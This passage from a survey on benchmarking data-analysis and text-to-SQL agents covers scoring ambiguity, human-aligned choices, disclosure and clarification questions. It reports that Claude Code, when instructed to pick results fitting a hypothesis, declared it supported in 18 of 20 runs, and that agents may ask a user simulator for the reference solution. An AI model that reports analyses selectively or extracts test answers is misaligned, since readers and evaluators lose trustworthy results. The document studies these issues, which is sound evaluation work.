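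One task asks for the average fee on a credit transaction of 50 euros. Some fee rules leave the credit field blank. A blank would normally mean "unknown", but at this company it means that the rule applies to every transaction. Leaving out the rules with blanks gives 0.353053 instead of the correct 0.352294. The agent with only the database could not have worked out this meaning from convention, so its error came from missing information. The agent with the manual had been told what a blank means and still made the same error. Giving an agent a detail therefore does not ensure that it uses it, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the whole manual made almost no difference on hard tasks.

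Ye also turned the contract's definitions into ready-made database queries, which returned the gold answer on all 176 of the hard tasks they covered. The definitions were therefore sufficient, so an agent that could look them up and still failed must have misapplied them or made some other mistake. The four models, in the table's order, answered 61%, 63%, 74% and 95% of these tasks correctly. These scores come close to measuring execution directly, though an agent that misunderstands a definition also counts as failing.

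The comparison between manual and contract is less clean, because seven of the contract's definitions include a sentence marked as an interpretation, and three of those settle points that the manual leaves open. The manual explains blank fields but not empty lists, which some columns use to mean "applies to everything". Reversing that interpretation in the ready-made queries changed the answer on 87 of 97 tasks about payments. Two other interpretations decide which band a value belongs to when it falls exactly on a boundary.

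Agents in every set-up could have worked out these interpretations from the data, but only the contract stated them. The contract's lead of 14 to 45 points over the manual therefore reflects both easier access to the rules and help in interpreting them. Ye notes that a fifth set-up, the contract without its interpretations, would separate the two effects, but did not run it.

When Ye reran the GLM contract agent with a small software fix, overall accuracy barely changed (57.9% and 60.3%), but the verdict changed on 94 of 401 tasks. A difference between single runs on a few tasks is therefore weak evidence, and a matched comparison needs many tasks or several runs of each.

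### Scoring each stage of the work

A benchmark can record how far the agent gets instead of changing what it knows. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) tests agents that must find the right databases in a catalogue before querying them. In one of its 815 tasks, the agent must identify the types of vocals in a song that shares its title with a certain film. The agent has to look up the film in one database and use its title in another.

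The benchmark checks in turn whether the agent chose exactly the right databases, whether it also got the structure of the work right (including which query feeds another), and whether every query returned the right result. In one fixed set-up, without clarification, the number of tasks passing each stage was:

| Model | Right databases | And right structure | And right results |
|---|---|---|---|
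| Claude Opus 5 | 482.5 | 282 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 489.5 | 269.5 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 421.5 | 235 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 455 | 253 | 85 |

Some counts include half-tasks because 105 tasks are ambiguous, and each of their two possible readings counts as half a task. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash both score 87, although GPT-5.6 Sol found the right databases for 68 more tasks. An end-to-end score would not show this difference.

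DeepSeek completed 37% of the tasks on which it had the structure right, compared with 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that DeepSeek writes better queries, because the two sets of tasks differ and DeepSeek's may have been easier. Luo and colleagues give the same warning about their conditional scores.

The structure stage is also hard to interpret. To pass it, an agent must match the benchmark's label for the type of task, such as "parallel" or "exploratory", which does not matter to users. Only 22 tasks require one query to feed another, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed 220 tasks at this stage, so most of those failures must come from wrong labels or unnecessary dependencies that the agent added.

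Luo and colleagues also ran a matched comparison on the 105 ambiguous tasks. For example, "the department" in "How many courses are offered by the department?" could mean physics or computer information systems, and each has its own database. Letting agents ask one question raised the share of cases in which they chose exactly the right database from 18–20% to 58–61%, depending on the model. Complete success rose from zero to 36–38%, but the zero is misleading because the benchmark requires agents to label these tasks "interactive", and agents that could not ask almost never did.

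Even the last stage, which looks like a test of execution, depends partly on what the agent was told. One request is for film titles from before 2000, but its gold query returns only five of them. The same request mentions a user's film lists but omits the gold query's restriction to users eligible for a trial. When Luo and colleagues gave agents the benchmark's own question for each database, the share of correct individual queries rose from 16–22% to 34–44%. Some of that gain came from better instructions for each database and some from conditions the original request had left out, but Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each contributed.

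## Scoring the choice when several readings are reasonable

A single gold answer is a poor standard when a query leaves the agent to choose among several reasonable readings. This was hardly a problem for the hidden targets in Ambig-DS, because only the user could say which column to predict. But a question about the average summer temperature has several sensible answers, and Gomm and colleagues want benchmarks to test whether agents make "reasonable, human-aligned choices" among them. "Human-aligned" can refer to at least four standards, and an agent can meet one while failing another.

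### Four meanings of "human-aligned"

Suppose 100 analysts answer the Copenhagen question independently from the small temperature file, and all of them take the mean over both years. These shares are invented:

| Reading | Answer | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| June to August, city station | 18.0 | 60 |
| June to August, both stations | 17.5 | 30 |
| July to September, city station | 17.0 | 10 |

Suppose too that most users mean the first reading, but that the person asking runs an outdoor swimming club with a season from July to September, and means the last. A human-aligned choice could then be:

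1. **The reading this user intended.** Only 17.0 is right.
2. **The reading most users would intend.** Only 18.0 is right.
3. **Any reading a competent analyst would defend.** All three answers are right, and so are some that none of the 100 analysts gave, such as the figure for the summer of 2025 alone.
4. **A spread of choices like that of human analysts.** No single answer is right or wrong, but over many runs the agent should return 18.0 about 60% of the time, 17.5 about 30% and 17.0 about 10%.

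No agent in this example can meet all four standards:

| Agent | This user | Most users | Defensible | Same spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 18.0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always answers 17.5 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Always answers 17.0 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Varies as the analysts do | In 10% of runs | In 60% of runs | Yes | Yes |

Benchmarks with one gold answer test the first meaning, using an annotator in place of the user. If nothing in the question or its context distinguishes the swimming club from other users, an agent that must answer immediately can only aim for the second meaning and rely on the club being typical. An agent that remembers the club's earlier requests could do better.

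The third meaning is closest to how people judge professional work, since a manager who left the method open can't fairly complain about a sound one. The fourth describes a population of answers, so it matters mainly when many people rely on the same agent. Analysts may also differ from users, preferring to use both stations because that uses more data, while most users picture a thermometer in the city.

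### Scoring against a list of accepted readings

A benchmark can test the third meaning by listing several accepted answers to each question. Let *G* be the set of accepted answers and *P* the set of answers the agent gives. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent found. Full coverage is the percentage of questions on which recall is 1.

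Suppose the list for the Copenhagen question is 18.0, 17.5 and 17.0. An agent that replies with 18.0, 17.0 and 16.5 (the city's average for June alone) has a precision and a recall of 2/3. An agent that gives only 18.0 has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/3, although its choice was good. Recall measures how fully an agent sets out the possible readings. When the agent must settle on one answer, precision shows whether its choice was defensible.

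Saparina and Lapata used these measures in their 2024 benchmark AMBROSIA, which has two or three reference queries for each ambiguous question. They told the models that a question might be ambiguous and asked for a query for every reading. Llama 3 70B, which had the highest recall, found 31% of the readings of ambiguous questions, and it found every reading for only 1.9% of those questions. On rewritten questions that each stated one reading, it was right 65% of the time.

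Most of the fall from 65% to 31% probably comes from giving too few readings per question. AMBROSIA's 1,277 ambiguous questions have 2,965 readings in total. A model that gave one reading per question and wrote the query correctly 65% of the time would have a recall of about 28%, close to Llama's 31%.

The model also strongly favoured some readings over others. When a condition could apply to one group or to two, as in the request for screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract, 98% of its correct queries applied the condition to both. This is a good choice by the second meaning if nearly everyone reads such requests that way. AMBROSIA records which readings exist but not how many people favour each, so it can't be used to check whether they do.

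Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used the two measures to train a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn. Their model replies with up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. The reward was recall on ambiguous questions and precision on clear ones, so an agent that always listed five readings would do well on the ambiguous questions but lose reward on the clear ones. The training data needed only the accepted answers, because the model learned to word the interpretations without examples.

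The table compares this model with others on ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA and from AmbiQT, a benchmark that none of them had trained on for this study. Each cell gives recall, precision and full coverage, in per cent:

| Model | AMBROSIA | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 22.5 / 30.8 / 3.8 | 20.5 / 27.2 / 9.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 46.2 / 48.9 / 18.3 | 60.5 / 63.2 / 38.2 |
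| Qwen3 4B, trained to copy examples | 68.5 / 75.6 / 58.8 | 32.9 / 51.4 / 9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the two rewards | 82.4 / 77.5 / 74.1 | 66.9 / 58.2 / 49.1 |

Full coverage rose from 1.9% for the best model of 2024 to 74.1% for a much smaller one, though on a test set of only 131 ambiguous questions. The model trained to copy examples did well on AMBROSIA but very badly on AmbiQT, so a good score on one benchmark can come from learning how its questions are built. The performance of the model trained with rewards dropped much less on AmbiQT.

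That model still gave some wrong answers to clear questions, where its precision was 74.7%. Saparina and Lapata argue that, at least where safety matters, giving extra readings does less harm than silently committing to a wrong one. That is reasonable for two or three short answers, but the Copenhagen file allows 36 readings, which is too many for a user to go through. Saparina and Lapata accept that an agent might do better to ask for clarification when a question has more than about five readings.

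### Readings that are missing from the list

Saparina and Lapata could list every intended reading in AMBROSIA because they had generated databases to support exactly those readings. Few real files limit the possible readings this way. If the list for the Copenhagen question has only the three answers above, an agent that answers 18.7, for the latest summer at the city station, scores zero even though many users would accept that reading.

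Pooling the work of several people can produce a longer list. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 12 research questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Eleven experts analysed the datasets independently and recorded their decisions. GPT-4 then generated further options, and the experts judged both one another's decisions and the model's. Agreement on the experts' decisions was 75% for ways of transforming the data and 80% for the choice of variables. Agreement on the model's suggestions was 27% and 13%, and many of them were left out of the final list of 536 decisions.

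BLADE also has to recognise a listed decision when an agent expresses it differently. A language model judges whether two descriptions of a variable mean the same thing, such as "player physicality" and how physically imposing a player is. For code, the benchmark traces how each column was computed, so the order of unrelated steps doesn't matter and an agent can get partial credit.

The language models of 2024 covered less than 27% of the listed ways to turn concepts into columns and less than 13% of the listed statistical models. These figures are a form of recall, so they show that the models produced few of the experts' options but don't measure the quality of the options they did produce.

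Gomm and colleagues say that BLADE and KramaBench still test agents against predefined sets of solutions that leave out some reasonable choices. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that KramaBench's tasks draw on collections of mixed data files in six domains. An expert panel can add solutions to a list, but it can't foresee everything a competent analyst might do.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a fixed list misses. It uses analyses of the red-card question that AI agents generated for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), which sorted the agents' decisions into 21 predefined categories. *ForkSCOPE* extracted 1,120 items from 207 analyses, and 33% of them fitted none of those categories.

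ForkSCOPE builds its list from the analyses themselves. It breaks each script into separate decisions and groups those that do the same thing under one label. It treats two labels as alternatives at one decision point if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script. Otherwise, the labels concern different questions. ForkSCOPE found 317 decision points with 777 options in 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones.

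This list covered at least 91% of the 11 decision points in the original team's codebook. But 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often had no counterpart in the codebook, and some of these came up in more than half of the analyses. The 60% probably overstates how many readings the codebook missed, because the examples include switching off all software warnings, which is not a reading of the question.

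The number of decision points also varied between 281 and 317 across repeated runs on the same input, although two independent builds agreed on every decision point that more than ten analyses had reached. Such a list is a good guide to what agents do, but it doesn't show which options are sound. All the AI analyses came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the agents had instructions to look for support for the hypothesis. People still have to judge each option before a benchmark can accept it.

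### Scoring against the spread of human choices

For the fourth meaning, an evaluator runs the agent many times on the same query and compares its choices with those of a group of people. Let $p_i$ be the share of analysts who choose method *i*, and $q_i$ the share of the agent's runs that do. Two numbers are useful:

$$M = \sum_i p_i q_i, \qquad D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

*M* is the chance that one run of the agent matches one analyst picked at random. *D*, the total variation distance between the two spreads, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no method.

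With the shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, an agent that always chooses the first method has

$$M = 0.60 \times 1 = 0.60, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40$$

An agent that copies the analysts' spread exactly has

$$M = 0.60^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.46, \qquad D = 0$$

The first agent's choice is the better guess for any one person. No strategy can score a higher *M*, because *M* is a weighted average of the $p_i$ and can't exceed the largest of them. But the agent matches the spread of preferences poorly, because it never uses the methods that 40% of the analysts prefer.

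Someone who asks the question once should use the first agent. But if a hundred research groups used it, they would all report 18.0, and readers would mistake this for strong agreement between independent studies. A hundred human analysts would have produced three different figures among them.

Small samples make *D* hard to interpret. If 20 analysts and 20 runs come from the same 60/30/10 population, *D* still averages about 0.16 by chance, so a distance of that size is not evidence that the agent and the analysts differ.

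### How agents' choices compare with analysts' choices

Agents vary from run to run. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task that a junior analyst might get. The models had to use records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, to work out how often departments reappointed people, then fit a regression to the results. Each model ran ten times with each combination of two prompt styles and four randomness settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

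Runs with identical settings often gave different estimates, even with the randomness setting at zero. The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander link to choices the instructions left open, such as how to sort the records and what to do with missing values. They compared the results with one human analysis but note that a different answer isn't necessarily wrong.

Bertran and colleagues studied this variation on a larger scale. They followed the design of "many-analyst" studies, in which separate teams test one hypothesis on the same data. In the best-known example, 20 of the 29 teams that examined the red-card question found significant evidence of bias. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents this dataset and two others, one from a trial of AI-assisted programming and one from American election surveys. They fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate, so that differences in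 their results would come from the method.

The runs used four models and five personas, ranging from a sceptic to an analyst told to maximise support for the hypothesis. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed a check by an AI auditor. Estimates from the election data still ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extreme personas, depending on the dataset. The auditor narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed much less.

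These results complicate distribution-based scoring because the agents' spread depends on the mix of models and personas, which the evaluator chooses. An evaluator could bring the spread closer to the human one by adjusting the mix, without improving any agent. A score for how well the two spreads match therefore measures an agent together with its prompt.

The variation seems to come largely from open choices rather than erratic execution. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents one human team's documented method, the estimates clustered around that team's result. But the study leaves open whether agents and people explore the same range of methods, and a similar amount of variation doesn't show that they do.

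Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared the methods directly. Their benchmark was a study in which 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the same question and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen teams from that study.

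Each run or team usually fitted several statistical models. Alizadeh and colleagues coded each model on 174 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether it included a given country. They then measured how similar pairs of models were by dividing the number of decisions that both models made by the number that at least one of them made:

| Pair of statistical models | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two human | about 0.45 |
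| Human and Codex | 0.45 |
| Human and Claude Code | 0.38 |
| Codex and Claude Code | 0.55 |
| Two Codex | 0.70 |
| Two Claude Code | about 0.45 |

Codex somewhat resembles the agent that always picks the most popular method. Its models were about as similar to human models as human models were to each other, but they were much more similar to one another. Alizadeh and colleagues say that Codex matched the diversity of the human teams. That description suits the number of models Codex fitted (about 18 per run, compared with 16 per team) better than it suits these similarities. Claude Code's models varied about as much as the human teams' models did, but they were less similar to the human models.

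Thirty-two human decisions never appeared in either agent's models. These included the use of data from Hungary, Latvia, Poland and three other eastern European countries, and a family of methods that estimate one underlying attitude from several survey answers. The agents were told to concentrate on "advanced welfare-state democracies", which may explain some of the missing countries.

Only four decisions were common among the agents but rare among people. One was plain linear regression, which appeared in 84% of Codex's models, 60% of Claude Code's and 8% of the human ones. The two counts aren't comparable, because a human decision counted if neither agent ever made it, while an agent decision had to appear in at least half of each agent's models and in fewer than 10% of the human models. This rule left out the agents' rare choices, so the figures don't show that people explore more than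 agents do.

In its main analysis, Claude Code usually put the number of immigrants and the rate of new arrivals into the same model to separate their effects. None of the 342 human models did this as its main test. Codex also avoided it, arguing that the two quantities move together and are hard to tell apart. Both arguments are reasonable, but a list of acceptable choices drawn from the human models would count Claude Code's choice as an error.

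Despite these differences in method, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. For attitudes to jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's estimates differed significantly from those of the human teams. Both agents' estimates did differ from the human ones on a combined scale of all the attitudes. Agents may therefore appear more similar to human teams when an evaluator compares their answers than when the evaluator compares their methods.

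### Scoring disclosure apart from the choice

If an agent reports 17.0 °C and adds that it used July to September, the swimming club can see that this is the figure it wanted, and other users can see that it isn't theirs. A benchmark can give credit for such a note whether or not it approves of the reading. It needs to compare the agent's reply with its code:

$$\text{disclosure} = \frac{\text{choices the reply states correctly}}{\text{choices the code makes}}$$

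The Copenhagen calculation involves four choices (months, years, station and kind of average). A reply that gives "the mean for June to August" states two of them, so it scores 50% for disclosure. False statements need a separate count, because a user told that the figure covers both stations, when it covers only one, is worse off than a user told nothing about stations. An agent that averages June alone and describes exactly what it did gets full marks for disclosure but none for its choice.

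The benchmark should probably count only choices that can noticeably change the answer. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by listing many trivial settings, which would hide the one that matters.

Saparina and Lapata tested disclosure in this way by showing three people 92 pairs of interpretations and answers from AMBROSIA and asking whether each interpretation fitted its answer, even if the answer was wrong. It did in 91.7% of the judgements, and all three judges agreed on 84% of the pairs. The test checks whether the interpretations are faithful to the answers but not whether they are complete, since a vague interpretation can fit an answer and still leave out an important choice.

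Balaji and colleagues measured completeness by linking the decisions in each script to statements in the written report. About 7% to 9% of decisions were silent, meaning they appeared in the code but not in the report. Yet only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses, and 53% in the human analyses, could be recovered from the report alone. A likely reason is that a choice is easier to spot in the report when the reader already knows about it from the code. Users usually read only the report, so the recovery rate is closer to their experience. The rate of silent decisions is also uncertain, because it roughly doubled when a different language model did the linking.

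Agents also choose the rule for drawing a conclusion. In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try various defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule fixed in advance fell from 10 to 2. Codex changed much less, from 3 supportive runs to 5. Scoring only the estimates would have missed almost all of Claude Code's change, but checking for a stated rule would have given some warning of it.

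For research, an agent should also disclose how many analyses it tried. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents can easily produce many plausible analyses, which makes selective reporting easier to do and harder to detect. In the immigration study, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, so a reader given an accurate description of only one would learn little about the others.

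Even a complete and honest note fails if the user doesn't take it in. In the user study in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), participants state their beliefs before and after using an interface that shows either one analysis or several, and the study also measures time and mental effort. A benchmark could use this design to test whether a note about the months changes what people think the temperature figure means.

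### What a score can mean when people disagree

Because *M* can't exceed the largest share, scores on different questions aren't directly comparable. In the 60/30/10 example, agents that always choose the same method score between 10% and 60%, so *M* can separate good guesses from bad ones. If analysts divided equally among five methods, every agent that used only those methods would score 20%, regardless of its judgement. That 20% would look much worse than the 60% in the first example, although each is the highest score possible on its question.

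Balaji and colleagues use a measure of disagreement that helps to identify such questions. The effective number of options is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The effective number of options is 5 for an equal split among five methods and about 2.2 for the 60/30/10 split. In the red-card analyses, only 17 of the 317 decision points had more than 1.5 effective options and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses. Serious disagreement about common decisions was therefore fairly concentrated, at least in that corpus, so a benchmark's reviewers could give most of their time to those few decisions.

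The share of analysts who made each choice doesn't show why they disagree. They may have chosen among equally good methods, or some may have made a mistake. They may also have guessed at something that only the user could know, in which case the query was uncooperative and the benchmark shouldn't reward any choice. Popularity is also weak evidence of quality. If 60 analysts out of 100 forget to remove duplicate rows, the most common answer is wrong.

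A panel of experts can remove obvious mistakes, but its members will disagree about borderline cases. In BLADE, trained analysts judging one another's work agreed only 75% to 80% of the time. An agent that falls a few points short on one panel's list may have made choices a different panel would have accepted.

Human choices can also reflect motives we would not want an agent to copy. A later analysis of the 73 teams in the immigration study found that researchers' views on immigration were associated with the methods they chose and the results they reported. When Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to hold anti-immigration views, the agents' average estimates barely changed, which counts against the agents under the fourth meaning of "human-aligned".

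## Scoring clarification questions and refusals

An uncooperative query lacks a detail that only the user can supply, so scoring the response against a gold answer or a list of accepted answers is unfair. For example, "What is the average temperature?" doesn't name a place. An agent scored against a gold answer gets credit for a lucky guess but none for asking which place the user means. To reward asking, a benchmark has to score what the agent does before it computes anything.

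### What to score instead of an answer

The agent has to notice that a detail is missing, ask about it in a form the user can answer, and then use the reply. If the agent asks "Could you clarify your request?", the user has to work out what is unclear, whereas with "Which place do you mean, and which period?" the user knows what to supply. Once the user has answered, the query has a single reading, so the agent's result can again be fairly scored against a gold answer.

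Sometimes nobody is available to answer a clarification question, for example when an agent prepares a report overnight. The agent should then decline and name the missing detail, so that the user can supply it in the morning. A refusal that doesn't name the detail deserves less credit because it doesn't help the user fix the request.

| First response | Unambiguous query | Ambiguous cooperative query | Uncooperative query |
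|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Right if the result is correct | Acceptable if the choice is reasonable and disclosed | Wrong, even if a guess matches the gold answer |
| Asks about an open detail | Needless | Acceptable if the question is worth its cost | Right |
| Declines and names the detail | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right if nobody can reply |

Most models in Ambig-DS asked for clarification on almost everything when allowed to, so a benchmark also needs clear queries, where any question counts as unnecessary.

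Even a low rate of needless questions adds up when most requests are clear. If 70 of 100 requests are unambiguous and 10 are uncooperative, an agent that asks on 90% of the uncooperative ones and 10% of the unambiguous ones will ask 9 necessary questions and 7 needless ones.

### BIRD-Interact and its simulated user

Someone has to answer the agent's questions during a test, and hiring people for thousands of conversations is impractical. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a text-to-SQL benchmark, instead uses a user simulator, a program built on a language model that plays the user. The benchmark has a full set of 600 tasks and a "Lite" set of 300 with simpler databases.

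Twelve trained annotators removed details from clear requests. Some requests became vague, such as one for "elderly people" where the reference query selects ages over 80. Others lost a technical detail, such as the number of decimal places. The annotators also deleted entries from the databases' documentation. In one task, a museum wants to know which artifacts need "urgent care", a term that depends on a score the documentation no longer defines. For each removed detail, the benchmark stores the piece of the reference query that settles it.

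The annotators had to confirm that nobody could solve a task without clarification and that an expert could rebuild the exact query after clarification. A task counts as "unsolvable" if the agent cannot be sure of matching the reference, so the benchmark mixes two of Gomm and colleagues' query types. For example, an agent could reasonably choose the number of decimal places, but it could not guess the museum's formula. Every task can be solved after clarification, so refusing is never the right response. Because every task starts with an ambiguous request, the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent asks for clarification when a request is already clear.

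The simplest simulator is a language model that has the reference query and instructions to answer as a user would. Such a simulator may give away the solution if the agent asks for it. Huo and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. In the first, a model sorts the agent's question into one of three categories:

- it concerns a detail that the annotators removed;
- it is reasonable and concerns something else that the reference query settles;
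- it is inappropriate, such as a request for the solution.

In the second stage, a model writes a reply to suit the category, using the relevant piece of the reference query or refusing to answer. (This refusal comes from the simulated user, and has nothing to do with whether the agent should decline a query.)

To test the design, they wrote 2,100 questions and had a language model judge the simulators' replies. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate questions that each simulator handled correctly:

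| Model behind the simulator | Single prompt | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.6% | 95.4% |

On legitimate questions, the single-prompt simulators already did well (88% to 92%), and the two-stage ones did slightly better (94% to 95%).

Human experts also played the user in 100 tasks with seven tested models. The models' success rates with human users had a correlation of 0.84 with their success rates under the two-stage GPT-4o simulator, and 0.61 with those under its single-prompt version. Seven models are too few to establish that 0.84 is a real improvement on 0.61. The comparison also doesn't measure how closely the simulator's replies matched those of human users.

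A simulator with access to the reference query can always supply the exact age at which someone counts as elderly. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with only a vague goal. Belkin's library users could not specify what they needed, so they would have been much less help to an agent.

### What happened when GPT-5 borrowed other models' questions

Each BIRD-Interact task has a follow-up request, which the model receives only after solving the first one. The benchmark has two settings. In the scripted setting, the model receives the database's documentation and may ask a limited number of questions before writing its query. In the agentic setting, the model decides when to explore the database, ask the user or submit a query, and each action uses part of a budget.

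In October 2025, GPT-5 completed both parts of 8.67% of tasks in the full set in the scripted setting and 17.00% in the agentic setting. On the opening request alone, it scored lowest of seven models in the scripted setting (14.5%) and highest in the agentic setting (29.2%).

These scores are more than a year old, and newer models do better. In 2026, Li and colleagues built a plain agent on Claude Opus 4.8 that solved about 127 of the Lite set's 300 opening requests, or 42%. The best of the seven models that Huo and colleagues had tested on that set solved 37%. The 42% is a minimum, because Li and colleagues ran their agent on only 171 of the tasks. The rules also differed, because the newer agent had no budget for its actions but could submit only once.

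Huo and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 did badly in the scripted setting because it communicated poorly, not because it wrote poor SQL. To test this, they gave it the clarification conversations from two better-scoring models, Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini, on the same tasks and asked it to write only the final query. Its success rate rose markedly with either model's conversations.

This matched comparison changed only the gathered information, so GPT-5 could evidently write some of the queries it had got wrong after its own conversations. But a borrowed conversation includes the other model's questions as well as the user's replies, and a question such as whether "repair cost" means the maintenance cost or the replacement cost passes on that model's analysis of the database. Giving o3-mini GPT-5's conversations would have been a useful check. GPT-5 ranked first in the agentic setting, which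 also suggests that its weakness was specific to the scripted dialogue.

An analysis of 50 failed cases supports the same explanation. Huo and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the failures to ambiguities that the models had not fully resolved. The tasks had about four ambiguities each, but the models asked for clarification only about once per task.

### Matching questions to a list of ambiguities

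A success rate combines the quality of an agent's questions with the quality of its code. Xu and colleagues score the questions separately in PrepBench, their benchmark for data preparation. Each task has a list *A* of annotated ambiguities, and the user simulator matches each question to at most one of them. If an agent asks *k* questions that together match a set *M* of different ambiguities, then

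$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a request has four listed ambiguities and the agent asks six questions. Three match different ambiguities, one repeats an earlier question, and two match no listed ambiguity. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.60. An agent that covered all four by asking ten questions, the maximum PrepBench allows for four ambiguities, would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 4/10, giving an F1 of only 0.57. The measure therefore discourages asking about everything.

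Ten models had F1 scores between 34.5 and 51.4 out of 100, with GPT-5.1-Codex the highest. Its code was correct on about 30% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 54.9% when it could, and 85.3% when it received a fully clarified request. Asking questions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to ambiguity.

Asking good questions helps little if the agent uses the replies poorly. GPT-4o had an F1 of 44.6, but being allowed to ask questions raised its accuracy by only about 4 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar F1 of 45.7 and gained much more. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also simulated the user for every model, so the matching may have favoured questions phrased in its style.

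F1 treats all ambiguities as equally important. A question about whether "$100+" includes exactly $100 counts as much as a question about which columns link two tables, although a mistake about the link can make every later step wrong. A sensible question about an ambiguity the annotators missed lowers precision. An agent that covers two ambiguities in one question gets credit for only one of them. Recall is undefined for a clear request, which has no ambiguities to find, so a benchmark needs a separate count of needless questions.

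### Correct answers with questions left unasked

Li and colleagues combine the two kinds of score by recording, for each task, whether the result was correct and whether the agent asked about every ambiguity on the annotators' list. They call a correct result a grounded success if the agent asked about all of them and an ungrounded success if it didn't. A wrong result is a silent failure if the agent didn't ask about all of them, which is a narrower definition than Zhou and colleagues use. Li and colleagues don't name the case where the agent asked about every ambiguity and the result was still wrong.

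Their plain agent decides when to ask clarifying questions. When they told it to plan its questions on BIRD-Lite, their selection of the Lite tasks, it planned an average of 4.1 questions per task but asked only 3.3, because it often became confident and went straight to writing SQL. Their remedy, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation. The agent can add questions to the list, but it cannot submit a query until it has asked or deliberately dropped each one.

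In the museum task, the agent began with five questions, including one about how to calculate an environmental risk factor. The simulated user said to rank the artifacts by a conservation index alone, so the agent dropped the risk factor question. When the user then said that the index was not the similarly named column in the database, the agent added a question about the index's formula.

The table compares the plain agent with PlanPool on BIRD-Lite, on BIRD-Full (a selection from the full set), and on Spider questions to which the researchers had added ambiguities. The fourth column follows from the other three, and the last gives the average number of questions per task:

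| Benchmark and agent | Grounded success | Ungrounded success | Silent failure | Wrong after asking everything | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-Lite, plain | 33.9% | 40.4% | 17.0% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| BIRD-Lite, PlanPool | 49.1% | 32.2% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 4.2 |
| BIRD-Full, plain | 31.6% | 35.6% | 19.1% | 13.7% | 2.0 |
| BIRD-Full, PlanPool | 48.0% | 19.1% | 8.4% | 24.5% | 3.6 |
| Spider, plain | 58.9% | 14.5% | 7.1% | 19.5% | 1.9 |
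| Spider, PlanPool | 70.7% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 19.9% | 2.5 |

The plain agent is right on 74.3% of the BIRD-Lite tasks, but on 40.4% of the tasks it is right with an ambiguity unasked.

PlanPool increased grounded successes on all three benchmarks, but on BIRD-Full its overall accuracy was the same as the plain agent's, at 67.1%, even though the simulated user answered 1.6 more questions per task. Silent failures fell by about 11 points, while wrong answers after full questioning rose by about the same amount.

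Requiring the agent to ask more questions raised its accuracy on BIRD-Lite from 64.9% with two required questions to 88.9% with ten, above PlanPool's 81.3%. With ten required, nearly five questions per task concerned minor matters or things the simulated user could not answer. The gain may also depend on the simulator's access to the reference query, which lets an agent that keeps asking collect details a real user might never have considered.

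### The bias in filtering with the tested agent

Li and colleagues kept only the tasks that their agent could solve when given the answers to all the listed ambiguities, which left 171 of 300 for BIRD-Lite and 225 of 600 for BIRD-Full. This suits their comparison of ways of asking with the same underlying model. But they filtered the tasks with the same model they tested, which limits what the results can show.

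The selected tasks suit Claude Opus 4.8. Another model may write worse SQL for some of them and so appear worse at clarification, even if it asks better questions. A fair comparison between models would need tasks that all of them can solve when the request is clear, or a separate score for each model on clarified versions of the same tasks.

Luck also affects which tasks remain. Suppose that, with full information, the agent solves each of 50 easier tasks 90% of the time and each of 50 harder tasks 30% of the time. Keeping only the tasks it solves in a single trial leaves about 45 easier tasks and 15 harder ones. If the agent tries those 60 again with the same information, it will solve about 45 of them (0.9 × 45 + 0.3 × 15), or 75%. About a quarter of the selected tasks would therefore fail even if clarification were perfect.

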